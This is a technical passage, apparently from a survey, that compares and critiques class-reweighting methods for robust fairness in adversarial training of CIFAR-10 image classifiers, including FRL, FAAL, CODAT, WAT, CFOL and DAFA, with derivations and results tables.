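Training starts from a network that has already had adversarial training. After each epoch, FRL measures both errors on 300 held-out images per class. Each class has a multiplier $\phi_k$ for each kind of error, starting at zero. If $E_k$ is the class's error and $\bar E$ the average, the update is

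$$\phi_k\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \phi_k+\alpha(E_k-\bar E-\tau)\},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

The printed algorithm leaves out the maximum with zero, although the method requires non-negative multipliers. With ten classes, a multiplier of $\phi$ on one class raises its weight from 0.1 to $0.1+0.9\phi$ and lowers every other class's weight to $0.1-0.1\phi$. This is also a game between the network and an opponent who sets weights. Hedge multiplies the weights, but this opponent adds to a class's weight in proportion to the violation and stops adding once the class is within the tolerance.

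Weights alone did not reduce boundary error well. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on deer's boundary error to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, the boundary error fell but clean error on deer rose. They therefore added a second update that enlarges the perturbation radius used in training for a class with boundary error $B_k$:

$$\epsilon_k\leftarrow\epsilon_k\,\exp\big(\alpha(B_k-\tau)\big),\qquad \epsilon_k\le 16/255.$$

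This formula doesn't subtract the average boundary error. Taken literally, it would enlarge the radius for every CIFAR-10 class, since even automobiles have a boundary error of 28% after ordinary adversarial training. Xu and colleagues probably meant to compare each class with the average, as their constraints do.

The table restates their CIFAR-10 results as accuracies under PGD, with a tolerance of 5 points.

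| Method | Clean, average / weakest | Robust, average / weakest |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.5% / 66.2% | 43.6% / 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% / 60.9% | 50.7% / 22.4% |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0% / 77.5% | 42.4% / 26.7% |
| FRL, radii only | 83.1% / 75.1% | 48.1% / 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% / 73.2% | 47.3% / 30.5% |

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) claims that FRL's class reweighting is "not actually useful to robust fairness". That seems too strong. In this table, weights alone raise the weakest class by 9.4 points over ordinary adversarial training and lower the average by 1.2 points.

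Li and Liu object instead that FRL gives up a good deal of average robust accuracy. That depends on the baseline. The full FRL method has a higher average than ordinary adversarial training, but it is 3.4 points below TRADES with β = 6. When Zhi and colleagues reran the comparison using AutoAttack and a ResNet-18, FRL was again 3.4 points below TRADES on average, and only 1.9 points ahead on the weakest class. It scored 46.1% on average and 26.4% on its weakest class, both lower than WAT's scores.

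### FAAL: new weights for every batch

Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL), by Zhang and colleagues, has no memory of earlier losses. It computes the class weights afresh for each batch:

1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD.

2. For each class, compute the average margin $m_k$. An image's margin is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class, minus the probability it gives to the correct one.

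3. Find the weights $w$ that solve

$$\max_{w\in\Delta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_km_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{1}{Kw_k}\le\tau.$$

4. Multiply the cross-entropy of each image from class $k$ by $Kw_k$, and update the network.

The constraint in step 3 limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights to $w$. The problem is convex, and Zhang and colleagues solve it with standard software, which adds very little to the training time. Lagrange multipliers show that, unless all the margins are equal, the solution has the form $w_k=c/(\lambda-m_k)$. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ make the weights add up to 1 and meet the limit exactly, and $\lambda$ is larger than every margin, so every weight is positive.

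With $\tau=0$, FAAL reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues mostly use $\tau=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, which still lets one class get up to 57% of the weight, leaving just under 5% for each of the others. CFOL with a uniform share of one half has almost the same limits, 55% and 5%.

The margin always lies between −1 and 1, so a few very confident mistakes can't dominate a class's average as they can with cross-entropy. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, choosing the weights by margin gave better worst-class accuracy than choosing them by cross-entropy.

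The class averages are noisy, though. A batch of 128 contains about 13 images from each CIFAR-10 class. On CIFAR-100, a typical batch has no images from about 28 of the 100 classes, and FAAL sets the margins for those classes to −1. About half of the remaining classes have only one image. FAAL's CIFAR-100 weights are therefore close to weights on individual images.

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that, with probability at least $1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)}$ for $n$ samples, FAAL's weighted loss exceeds the average loss on shifted test data. As printed, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the $O(n)$ term can cancel $\tau n$. They probably meant a term that grows more slowly than $n$. Even then, the theorem would concern changes in class frequencies and would not bound the largest class risk.

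### Fine-tuning in two epochs

FAAL's most useful result is that it can repair an existing network quickly. Zhang and colleagues started from a WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary adversarial training and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Further training | Average | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 24.4% |
| FRL, 80 epochs | 47.0% | 33.1% |
| WAT, 2 epochs | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| FAAL, 2 epochs | 50.8% | 35.7% |
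| FAAL with AWP, 2 epochs | 52.5% | 36.9% |

FAAL gains 11.3 points on the weakest class and loses 1.7 on average. With adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a separate technique that also perturbs the network's parameters during training, the weakest class gains 12.5 points and the average doesn't change. Continuing FAAL for 4 to 8 epochs made little difference to the weakest class, whose accuracy stayed between 34.0% and 35.8%.

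The comparison with WAT is not very informative because the run lasts only two epochs, and WAT weights the classes equally in the first. Even in the second, with WAT's usual step size, a class whose loss was 0.3 above another's would have only 3% more weight. WAT is therefore too slow for short fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't show that its weights would be worse in a longer run.

On PreAct-ResNet18, a smaller network, FAAL and FRL were nearly tied. Two epochs of FAAL raised accuracy on the weakest class from 12.9% to 31.1% and lowered average accuracy from 47.4% to 45.5%. Eighty epochs of FRL gave 30.7% and 44.5%, so FAAL's main advantage on this network is shorter training time.

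Zhang and colleagues also trained this network from scratch. FAAL reached 49.1% on average and 33.7% on the weakest class, compared with 46.2% and 30.7% for WAT. However, they averaged FAAL's parameters over the second half of training, which WAT doesn't do. Parameter averaging often improves robustness on its own, so the three-point leads may not come entirely from the class weights.

### CODAT's closed form

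Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT), by Zhi and colleagues, replaces the KL limit with one on the chi-squared divergence:

$$K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k-\frac1K\Big)^2\le\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the allowed set of weightings and is unrelated to Hedge's step size. This limit is useful because it gives the worst weighting a simple formula.

Let $\bar R$ be the mean of the class risks $R_k$ and $V$ their variance, and write $d_k=p_k-1/K$. Since the $d_k$ add up to zero, the weighted risk is

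$$\sum_kp_kR_k=\bar R+\sum_kd_kR_k=\bar R+\sum_kd_k(R_k-\bar R).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_kd_k^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_k(R_k-\bar R)^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{K}}\,\sqrt{KV}=\sqrt{\eta V}.$$

Equality holds when the $d_k$ are proportional to $R_k-\bar R$ and use up the whole limit, which gives

$$p_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{V}}\,(R_k-\bar R)\right),\qquad \sum_kp_kR_k=\bar R+\sqrt{\eta V}.$$

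CODAT therefore does not need to compute the weights. It uses the class losses in each batch to directly minimise $\bar R+\sqrt{\eta V}$, the mean class risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation between classes.

### When the formula gives negative weights

This derivation requires the weights to add up to 1. Zhi and colleagues also state at the start of their proof that the weights must be non-negative, but they solve the problem without that condition. The formula therefore gives a negative weight to any class whose risk is more than $1/\sqrt\eta$ standard deviations below the mean. This threshold is 1.8 standard deviations for their ResNet-18 setting of $\eta=0.3$ and 1.1 for their WideResNet setting of $\eta=0.8$. With ten classes, the weights are guaranteed to be non-negative if and only if $\eta\le1/9$.

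Suppose nine classes have a risk of 1.0 and one easy class has a risk of 0.4. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so with $\eta=0.8$ CODAT's objective is

$$0.94+\sqrt{0.8}\times0.18\approx1.10.$$

A weighted average with nonnegative weights can't exceed the largest class risk, which is 1.0. The formula reaches 1.10 by giving the easy class a weight of about −0.17.

Suppose the network gets worse on the easy class until its risk is also 1.0. The standard deviation becomes zero and the objective falls to 1.00. Minimising it would therefore favour the worse network, even though no class has improved. The same happens with $\eta=0.3$, where the objective falls from 1.04 to 1.00.

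The claimed equivalence with the worst weighting therefore fails whenever a weight is negative. The result is then only an upper bound, because allowing negative weights can't lower the maximum. The correct solution gives the easiest classes zero weight and applies a similar formula to the others. This solution would be quick to compute for ten classes.

This could happen in real training. In Xu and colleagues' class-by-class figures for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the robust error rates have a mean of 55.3% and a standard deviation of 15.6 points, and automobiles are 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. If these error rates were the class risks, $\eta=0.3$ would give automobiles a weight of 0.03 and cats 0.20. With $\eta=0.8$, the weights would be −0.02 and 0.26, so the network would train to do slightly worse on automobiles. CODAT uses cross-entropy and noisy batch averages,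 so the actual weights would differ.

Zhi and colleagues tested values of $\eta$ up to 2.0 and found that worst-class accuracy rose and then fell as $\eta$ increased. They attribute the fall to an overly conservative model. Another possible cause is that at $\eta=2$ these error rates would give automobiles, ships and trucks negative weights.

### CODAT against WAT

CODAT still did well in Zhi and colleagues' experiments. The table shows average and weakest-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

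| Dataset and network | WAT | CODAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.8% / 30.9% | 46.6% / 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 50.1% / 30.3% | 50.2% / 33.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 47.0% / 33.3% | 46.3% / 38.6% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 29.7% / 11.6% | 29.5% / 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 26.0% / 1% | 22.9% / 2% |

With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CODAT's lead on the weakest class is 14 test images, about one standard error. That result alone is weak evidence, but CODAT leads on the weakest class in all five rows, and its average accuracy is within a point of WAT's in four of them. The exception is CIFAR-100, where its average is 3.1 points lower than WAT's and it classifies only one more image correctly in the weakest class.

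Zhi and colleagues chose $\eta$ for CIFAR-10 from twenty values by comparing robust accuracies, apparently on the test images. Worst-class accuracy is noisy, so picking the best of twenty runs could account for a lead of about a point. CODAT is probably a little better than WAT for the weakest class on datasets with ten classes, but repeated runs could change that conclusion.

The set of allowed weights is also quite small. With ten classes, the hardest class can get at most 26% of the weight at $\eta=0.3$ and 37% at $\eta=0.8$. These maximums are well below the limits of CFOL and FAAL, so good results on the weakest class evidently don't require extreme weights.

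### Conditional value at risk over classes

Another way to limit the class adversary is to cap the weight of each class. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Applied to classes, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{p\in\Delta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_kR_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k\le\frac{1}{\alpha K}.$$

To solve it, one gives each class the maximum weight, in decreasing order of risk, until the weights add up to 1. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.2$, the two worst classes each get half the weight. With $\alpha=1$ the result is the mean risk, and with $\alpha=1/K$ it is the largest class risk.

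Pethick and colleagues show how this relates to CFOL's uniform share $\gamma$, which caps each class's weight at $1-(K-1)\gamma/K$. CVaR has the same cap if

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)K+\gamma}.$$

For ten classes and $\gamma=1/2$, the cap is 55% and $\alpha$ is 0.18. CVaR allows more weightings than CFOL because it has the same cap but no minimum share for each class. For example, it can put 55% on cats, 45% on deer and nothing on the other eight classes.

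The objectives can therefore differ substantially. If the risks were 0.8 for cats, 0.75 for deer and 0.4 for each of the other classes, CVaR would give $0.55\times0.8+0.45\times0.75\approx0.78$. CFOL's objective, half the mean plus half the maximum, would be 0.64. An increase in the risk of ships would raise CFOL's objective immediately but would not affect CVaR until ships became one of the two worst classes.

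Pethick and colleagues compared CFOL with class-level CVaR and with focused online learning, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's method of weighting individual images. They trained all three methods on adversarial examples and tuned them for the weakest class on CIFAR-10. The table gives average and weakest-class robust accuracy under PGD-20.

| Method | What it weights | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
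| AT | Nothing | 51.4% / 23.5% | 36.9% / 5.9% | 28.2% / 0% |
| CVaR | Classes | 51.7% / 24.4% | 38.6% / 6.5% | 28.7% / 0% |
| Focused online learning | Images | 51.1% / 23.7% | 37.4% / 7.4% | 27.2% / 0% |
| CFOL | Classes | 50.1% / 32.0% | 37.6% / 12.3% | 25.2% / 4% |

CVaR barely helps the weakest class, even though it allows every weighting that CFOL allows. Pethick and colleagues point to its high variance. With about 13 images per class in a batch, the classes that look worst can easily change from one batch to the next, so over many batches the weights may end up fairly even.

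### Is an unrestricted adversary too pessimistic?

Zhang and colleagues justify FAAL's limit by arguing that distributionally robust optimisation without such a limit is "overly pessimistic" and often does no better than ordinary adversarial training. They cite a proof from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016). That proof covers an adversary who can weight every image separately, but not one who must weight whole classes.

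The adversary in Hu and colleagues' paper chooses a weight for each data point, subject to a limit on the divergence from the original distribution. Their first theorem measures loss by whether the classifier is right or wrong. In this case the adversary simply shifts as much weight as it can from correctly classified points to misclassified ones. How much error this produces depends only on the original error rate $e$. With a chi-squared limit of size $\delta$, the derivation of CODAT's formula gives

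$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until this reaches 1. The expression increases with $e$, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Robust training of this kind would choose the same classifier as ordinary training.

An adversary who weights whole classes can't give misclassified cats more weight than other cats. Suppose one network has a robust error of 50% in every class, and another has 86% on cats and 46% on each of the other nine classes. Both average 50%, so an adversary who weights single images can do equally well against either. An adversary who weights classes can force an error of 86% on the second network but only 50% on the first. Minimising the worst-class error can therefore select a different network from minimising the average.

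Two more theorems cover the smooth losses used in training. The first shows that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the robust objective still has a solution that is optimal for the original distribution. The second shows that, for classifiers with a single numerical output, a stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. Here too, the adversary weights individual points rather than classes. Changing the shape of the loss affects a cat image and a ship image with equal losses in the same way, so it can't reproduce weights that depend on the class.

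Hu and colleagues attribute the pessimism partly to the adversary having too much freedom, and they remedy this by assuming some structure in how the distribution can change. Requiring all images in a class to have the same relative weight is one such assumption, so their theorems seem to support weighting classes more than they count against it. The results of Pethick and colleagues fit this reading, since weighting images left worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, while weighting classes with CFOL raised it by 8.5 points.

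Group DRO, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, is a better precedent for them because it weights whole groups and needed strong regularisation. This is a reason to be cautious about training with extreme weights, but it doesn't show that an unrestricted class adversary fails in adversarial training. WAT, which sets no fixed limit on the class weights, is a counterexample on CIFAR-10.

### Is Hedge a heuristic?

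Hedge is closer to CODAT than Zhi and colleagues' description of it as a heuristic suggests. If Hedge used only the current losses, it would solve much the same kind of problem as FAAL and CODAT, but with an entropy bonus where they use a limit. The main difference is that Hedge also uses earlier losses.

Hedge also has the stronger guarantee for its weights, because its regret bound covers all of training. CODAT's theorem covers a single network at one point in training, and only when none of the weights is negative. It doesn't guarantee anything about training as a whole or about the final network.

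Zhi and colleagues also object that WAT and CFOL set the weights and train the network in separate steps. This objection has more merit, and CODAT does avoid the problem. Its weights depend only on the current risks, so its training is ordinary gradient descent on a single function, and the network and the class adversary cannot cycle in response to each other.

But CODAT gets this consistency by minimising $\bar R+\sqrt{\eta V}$ rather than the worst-class risk. For the CIFAR-10 error rates above and $\eta=0.3$, this objective is 55.3% + 8.5% = 63.8%, whereas the error on cats is 82.7%. With ten classes, the objective is certain to be at least as large as the largest class risk only if $\eta\ge9$. When $\eta$ is that large, the formula for the weights gives a negative weight to any class whose risk is more than a third of a standard deviation below the mean. Hedge targets the largest risk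 directly, though without a guarantee for any single network.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether accumulating errors across batches helps. When Pethick and colleagues trained with the same base loss, CFOL, which accumulates errors over the whole run, did much better than CVaR, which responds to one batch at a time. But FAAL and CODAT also respond to one batch at a time, and both did better on the weakest CIFAR-10 class than WAT, which accumulates errors. A fairer test would run all of these rules with the same base loss, checkpoint selection and parameter averaging, over several seeds.

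## Where does shifting weight between classes stop helping?

All of these rules give a class more weight when the network does badly on it. This helps only if the extra weight makes the network more robust on new images of that class without making it too much worse on the others. It usually helps on CIFAR-10, but it can fail when classes are similar, when the network memorises training images, when checkpoints are unstable, or when extra weight barely affects a class.

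### Similar classes

When an attack makes a CIFAR-10 network misclassify a cat, the network usually predicts another animal, often "dog". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that weighting rules should account for this. When Hedge raises the weight of cats, the rescaling lowers every other class's weight by the same factor, whether or not that class resembles a cat.

In one experiment, they trained one network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on the same cat images and four non-animal classes. Cats were the least robust class in the first network and the most robust in the second. Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the other classes in the network's outputs, but showed no relation to the variance within the class. Ten classes is a small sample for a correlation, but the result counts against the explanation Xu and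 colleagues modelled with two Gaussians, that classes differ in robustness because they differ in spread.

A small example shows why the neighbours matter. Suppose three classes lie on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. Class A is centred at 0, B at 2 and C at −3, and the boundaries are halfway between neighbouring centres. Moving the boundary with B to cut A's error by 3 percentage points raises B's error by 3.4 points. Getting the same reduction from the boundary with C, which is farther from A, raises C's error by more, 4.6 points.

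DAFA (Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training) turns this into a rule for pairs of classes. After 70 epochs of ordinary TRADES training, it computes $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. In each pair, the harder class is the one with the lower $p_i(i)$, and it takes some weight from the easier one:

$$W_i=1+\lambda\Big[\sum_{j\text{ easier than }i}p_i(j)\,p_j(j)\ -\sum_{j\text{ harder than }i}p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big].$$

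For example, suppose the network gives attacked cats an average probability of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.03 for "truck", and gives the correct class 0.45 on dogs and 0.65 on trucks. With $\lambda=1$, cats gain 0.11 in weight from dogs but only 0.02 from trucks, and the total weight stays the same.

The weight then has two uses in the loss for an image of class $y$:

$$W_y\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le W_y\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

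Each class's weight multiplies its clean loss and scales its perturbation radius. If cats have a larger radius than dogs, the network learns to keep a wider region around each cat, which moves the boundary towards the dogs. The weights stay fixed for the rest of training, so this isn't a no-regret algorithm. They are also mild. With $\lambda=1$ every weight is below 2, so with ten classes no class can have more than a fifth of the total weight.

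Zhao and colleagues have rerun DAFA, and so have Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) in *TRIX*. The table gives average and weakest-class robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues used AutoAttack, while the DAFA and *TRIX* groups used a faster, related attack.

| Experiment | TRADES | WAT | DAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 3 seeds | 49.8% / 21.3% | 46.3% / 28.6% | 49.1% / 30.5% |
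| Medi and colleagues, 5 seeds | 49.7% / 23.1% | 46.2% / 28.8% | 49.5% / 30.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 48.2% / 25.9% | 46.0% / 29.5% | 48.1% / 29.0% |

DAFA's weakest class is about as robust as WAT's, to within two points. The clear difference is in the average, which falls by 2 to 4 points with WAT and by less than one with DAFA. This makes sense because the game behind WAT minimises only the largest class risk, so its objective doesn't account for declines in other classes, such as trucks.

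Most of DAFA's gain comes from the loss weights. In an ablation by Lee and colleagues, the weights alone raised accuracy on the weakest class to 28.1%, the class-specific radii alone raised it to 23.6%, and the two together raised it to 30.5%.

An obvious weakness of the approach is that a weak class's neighbours are often weak too. Dogs are among the less robust classes on CIFAR-10, and if they were only slightly more robust than cats, taking weight from them could make them the weakest class. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the worst class can change, but they found a net gain in their experiments.

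### Weights lose force as the network fits its training images

Class weights act only through the training loss. If a large network fits every training image almost perfectly, every class loss is close to zero, and so is any weighted sum of them, so shifting weight between classes changes almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues noted the same problem in group DRO, where a network with almost no average training loss also has almost no worst-group training loss. The network still does badly on new images from the weak groups, which is why group DRO needed strong regularisation.

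Adversarial training is less exposed to this problem, because attacked images are much harder to fit. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images typically ends well short of 100%, so the weights keep some effect throughout training. But robust overfitting weakens that effect late in training. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images separately. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest images but hardly moved on the easiest, and test accuracy under attack began to fall rapidly. The network is mostly memorising hard images at this stage, and a class adversary that responds to training errors will treat the drop in training error as progress.

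The clearest evidence that favouring weak classes makes overfitting worse comes from datasets with classes of unequal size. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. The next table gives PGD-20 accuracy on the rare classes. RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL are earlier methods that adjust the loss or the attack to favour rare classes.

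| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AT | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| RoBal | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| REAT | 29.1% | 11.6% |
| AT-BSL | 22.0% | 8.7% |
| Self-distillation | 36.9% | 36.2% |

Between the best checkpoint and the last, the three earlier methods lost more than half of their robust accuracy on rare classes, but only about 7 points over all classes. A class with a hundred or so images is easy to memorise. The same mechanism applies to CIFAR-10's cat class, but the effect should be milder because that class has 5,000 images.

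Early stopping is the simplest remedy for the late decline, and both WAT and CFOL already select a checkpoint. Cho and colleagues use a more thorough method. They first train a network for 30 epochs on a sample with equal numbers from each class, then train the main network to match the first network's outputs as well as the labels. This almost removed the decline.

### The weakest class can differ between training and test images

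*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that, in an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the class with the lowest robust accuracy on training images was not the one with the lowest robust accuracy on test images. A rule that weights classes by their robust accuracy on training images would therefore favour the wrong class. After fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL, the training and test rankings of the classes agreed even less.

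The paper attributes the diverging rankings to methods that weight classes by their robustness on the training set, and lists FRL, WAT and FAAL as examples. But FRL and WAT set their weights using held-out images. If FRL still makes the rankings diverge, the more likely cause is that the network memorises the images with extra weight, so training accuracy on those classes rises more than test accuracy.

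Part of the divergence may also be harmless. When a method makes classes more equal, small random differences decide the ranking, so the two rankings agree less. This can't explain all of the divergence, though, because the paper's proposed method protects the weakest class at least as well and keeps the rankings closer together.

That method comes from a bound on worst-class error. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of attacked images from class $j$ that the network takes for class $i$, with zeros on the diagonal. Column $j$ then adds up to the robust error of class $j$, and the largest column sum, written $\|C\|_1$, is the worst-class error. With $K$ classes and at least $m$ training images in each, the bound has the form

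$$\|C_{\text{new}}\|_1\ \le\ \nu\,\|C_{\text{train}}\|_2+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi+\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\Big]}\right).$$

Here $\|C\|_2$ is the spectral norm (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector), $\gamma$ is a margin, $n$ is the number of layers, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $\Phi$ depends on the size of the layers' weights and is typically very large for deep networks. The proof uses PAC-Bayesian theory. It starts from the average error of a network with random noise in its parameters, then bounds how much the noise can change the outputs.

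The bound requires $m>8K$. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and $8K=800$, so the bound doesn't apply. CIFAR-10 meets the condition, but the constant $\nu$ may make the bound too loose to be useful. In the paper's test of a million random ten-class matrices, $\nu$ never had to exceed 1.16, but random matrices have similar errors in every column. If one class has all the errors and they are spread evenly over the other nine, $\nu$ must be 3, and the bound is meant to control this kind of imbalance between classes. The spectral norm is never below the average error, so with $\nu=3$ the bound guarantees nothing once average robust error on the training images exceeds one third.

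The theory is more useful as motivation for a penalty. The spectral norm equals $\sum_{ij}u_iC_{ij}v_j$ for two particular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and its derivative with respect to $C_{ij}$ is $u_iv_j$. Counting errors gives no usable gradient, so the penalty replaces each entry with a smooth loss on the images of class $j$ that the network takes for class $i$, and multiplies it by $u_iv_j$. The penalty is still a form of weighting, although the paper presents it as an alternative. It weights particular confusions, such as cats that the network takes for dogs, instead of all cats.

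Fine-tuning for two epochs with the penalty and a margin of zero gave these average and weakest-class accuracies under AutoAttack. AWP is the weight-perturbation technique that FAAL also used.

| Starting network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.5% / 23.2% | 53.5% / 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with AWP | 56.2% / 25.8% | 54.7% / 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 1 million generated images | 61.0% / 33.8% | 61.1% / 36.3% |
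| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, 1 million generated images | 63.3% / 35.1% | 63.0% / 38.6% |

The first row is among the best results for any method, because the weakest class gains 13 points and the average also rises. FAAL with AWP came close from the same starting point, with an average of 52.5% and 35.4% on the weakest class.

The last two rows start from networks that another group trained with a million extra images from a generative model. Although this training did not target the weakest class, the networks are already almost as robust on that class as the fine-tuned networks in the first two rows, and their averages are much higher. The penalty then adds only 2.5 to 3.5 points. When more training data is available, using it is probably a better first step than adjusting class weights.

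### Weakest-class accuracy changes between checkpoints

Wei, Wang and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper on Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA) that weakest-class accuracy swings between checkpoints. A weighting rule that reacts to each swing may be responding to noise, and stopping training at an arbitrary epoch may by chance produce a network with low weakest-class accuracy.

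CFA adapts the training attack to each class and regularises easy classes more strongly than hard ones. DAFA, by contrast, uses larger radii for hard classes. Lee and colleagues cite CFA's finding that giving the worst class a large $\beta$, the weight on TRADES's stability term, can lower average clean accuracy without making that class more robust. They saw the same effect, so DAFA's weight multiplies only the clean loss.

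CFA's other part averages the network's parameters over training, subject to a minimum robustness for the weakest class. Checkpoints from late in one run are similar enough for averaging them to work well in practice.

This seems to remove much of the instability on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues measured a standard deviation in weakest-class accuracy of 1.2 points for TRADES, 1.3 for WAT and 0.04 for CFA. Medi and colleagues found a smaller reduction, from 0.8 to 0.3. Neither group found a reduction on CIFAR-100.

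CFA's effect on accuracy depends on the comparison. Lee and colleagues averaged results over the last five epochs and found that CFA raised accuracy on the weakest class from 21.3% to 27.6% and average accuracy from 49.8% to 50.8%. Zhao and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint, and CFA beat TRADES by only 0.8 points on the weakest class, but by 2.2 points on average. CFA's benefit for the weakest class therefore seems to come mostly from avoiding bad checkpoints. WAT and CFOL could also use CFA's weight averaging.

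### A class that hardly improves

Any class can be improved, since a network that labels every image "cat" never misclassifies a cat. But some classes may improve only if the others get much worse, and minimising the worst-class risk means accepting that trade-off.

Suppose there are two classes, and $s$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the learner favours class A:

$$R_A=0.80-0.02\,s,\qquad R_B=0.20+0.40\,s.$$

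Class A has the larger risk for every value of $s$, so the worst-class risk is lowest at $s=1$. Moving from $s=0$ to $s=1$ lowers A's risk from 0.80 to 0.78 and raises B's from 0.20 to 0.60.

Hedge leads the learner to favour A. At $s=0$ the risks differ by 0.6, so with a step size of 0.1 the ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of $e^{0.06}$ per epoch. After 50 epochs the ratio passes 20 to 1, and favouring A then lowers the weighted loss. A still has the larger risk after the learner switches, so its weight keeps growing.

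The algorithm works correctly here, and the problem is the objective. The easiest remedy is to limit the weights. In this example, CFOL with a uniform share of one half would never give A more than 75% of the samples, and the switch happens only above 95%. The limits in FAAL and CODAT work the same way.

Class weighting helps the cat class in CIFAR-10 with a moderate loss elsewhere, and extra data helps it further, so that class is unlike the example. CIFAR-100 may be closer to the example, at least in the run by Zhao and colleagues, where WAT lost far more on average than it gained on the weakest ten classes.

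### Should hard images count for more or for less?

Lee and colleagues find that a network becomes more robust when its hardest training images count for less, which appears to conflict with worst-class training. When they removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images late in training, average robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

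They attribute this to memorisation. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images can get up to 100% of them right under attack, while one that hasn't trained on them gets about 0% right. The low figure is partly due to the selection, because the hardest images are by definition those that networks get wrong. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave a robust accuracy of 8.7%, worse than guessing. Ordinary training on the same images gave a clean accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest, so the hardest images do contain useful information.

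Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, keeps all the images but softens the labels of the hard ones. It records how often the network misclassifies each clean image during the first 90 epochs and rescales this to a difficulty $S$ between 0 and 1. The target probability for the correct class then becomes

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,S,$$

and the other classes share the remainder equally. If $\lambda=0.6$, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 and the hardest gets 0.6. Cross-entropy stops pushing the hardest image's probability upwards once it reaches 0.6, so the network has less reason to memorise it. With ordinary adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.2%.

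These results don't directly contradict WAT and CFOL, which weight classes rather than individual images. An image can be hard because its class is hard or because it is a strange example of its class. Class weights raise the influence of every cat, including strange cats that the network can only memorise. If hard images are concentrated in weak classes such as cats, which seems likely, smoothing them would reduce the influence of cats overall. Lee and colleagues report average accuracy in their main comparisons, and this could improve even if accuracy on cats fell. A natural compromise would be to weight the classes and measure each image's difficulty relative to others in its class.

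*Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also picks out individual hard images, by their high cross-entropy, but makes them more varied through data augmentation. It reports improvements of 2.13% in average robustness and 4.50% in worst-class robustness for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. This fits the memorisation account well, since seeing the same unusual image more often helps less than seeing different versions of it.

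### Changing the labels or the attack instead

Zhao and colleagues also soften labels, but they do it by class and in the opposite direction, giving hard classes sharper labels. In a first test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they used a smoothing of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones instead of 0.2 for all. Robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the other, while the average stayed at about 52%.

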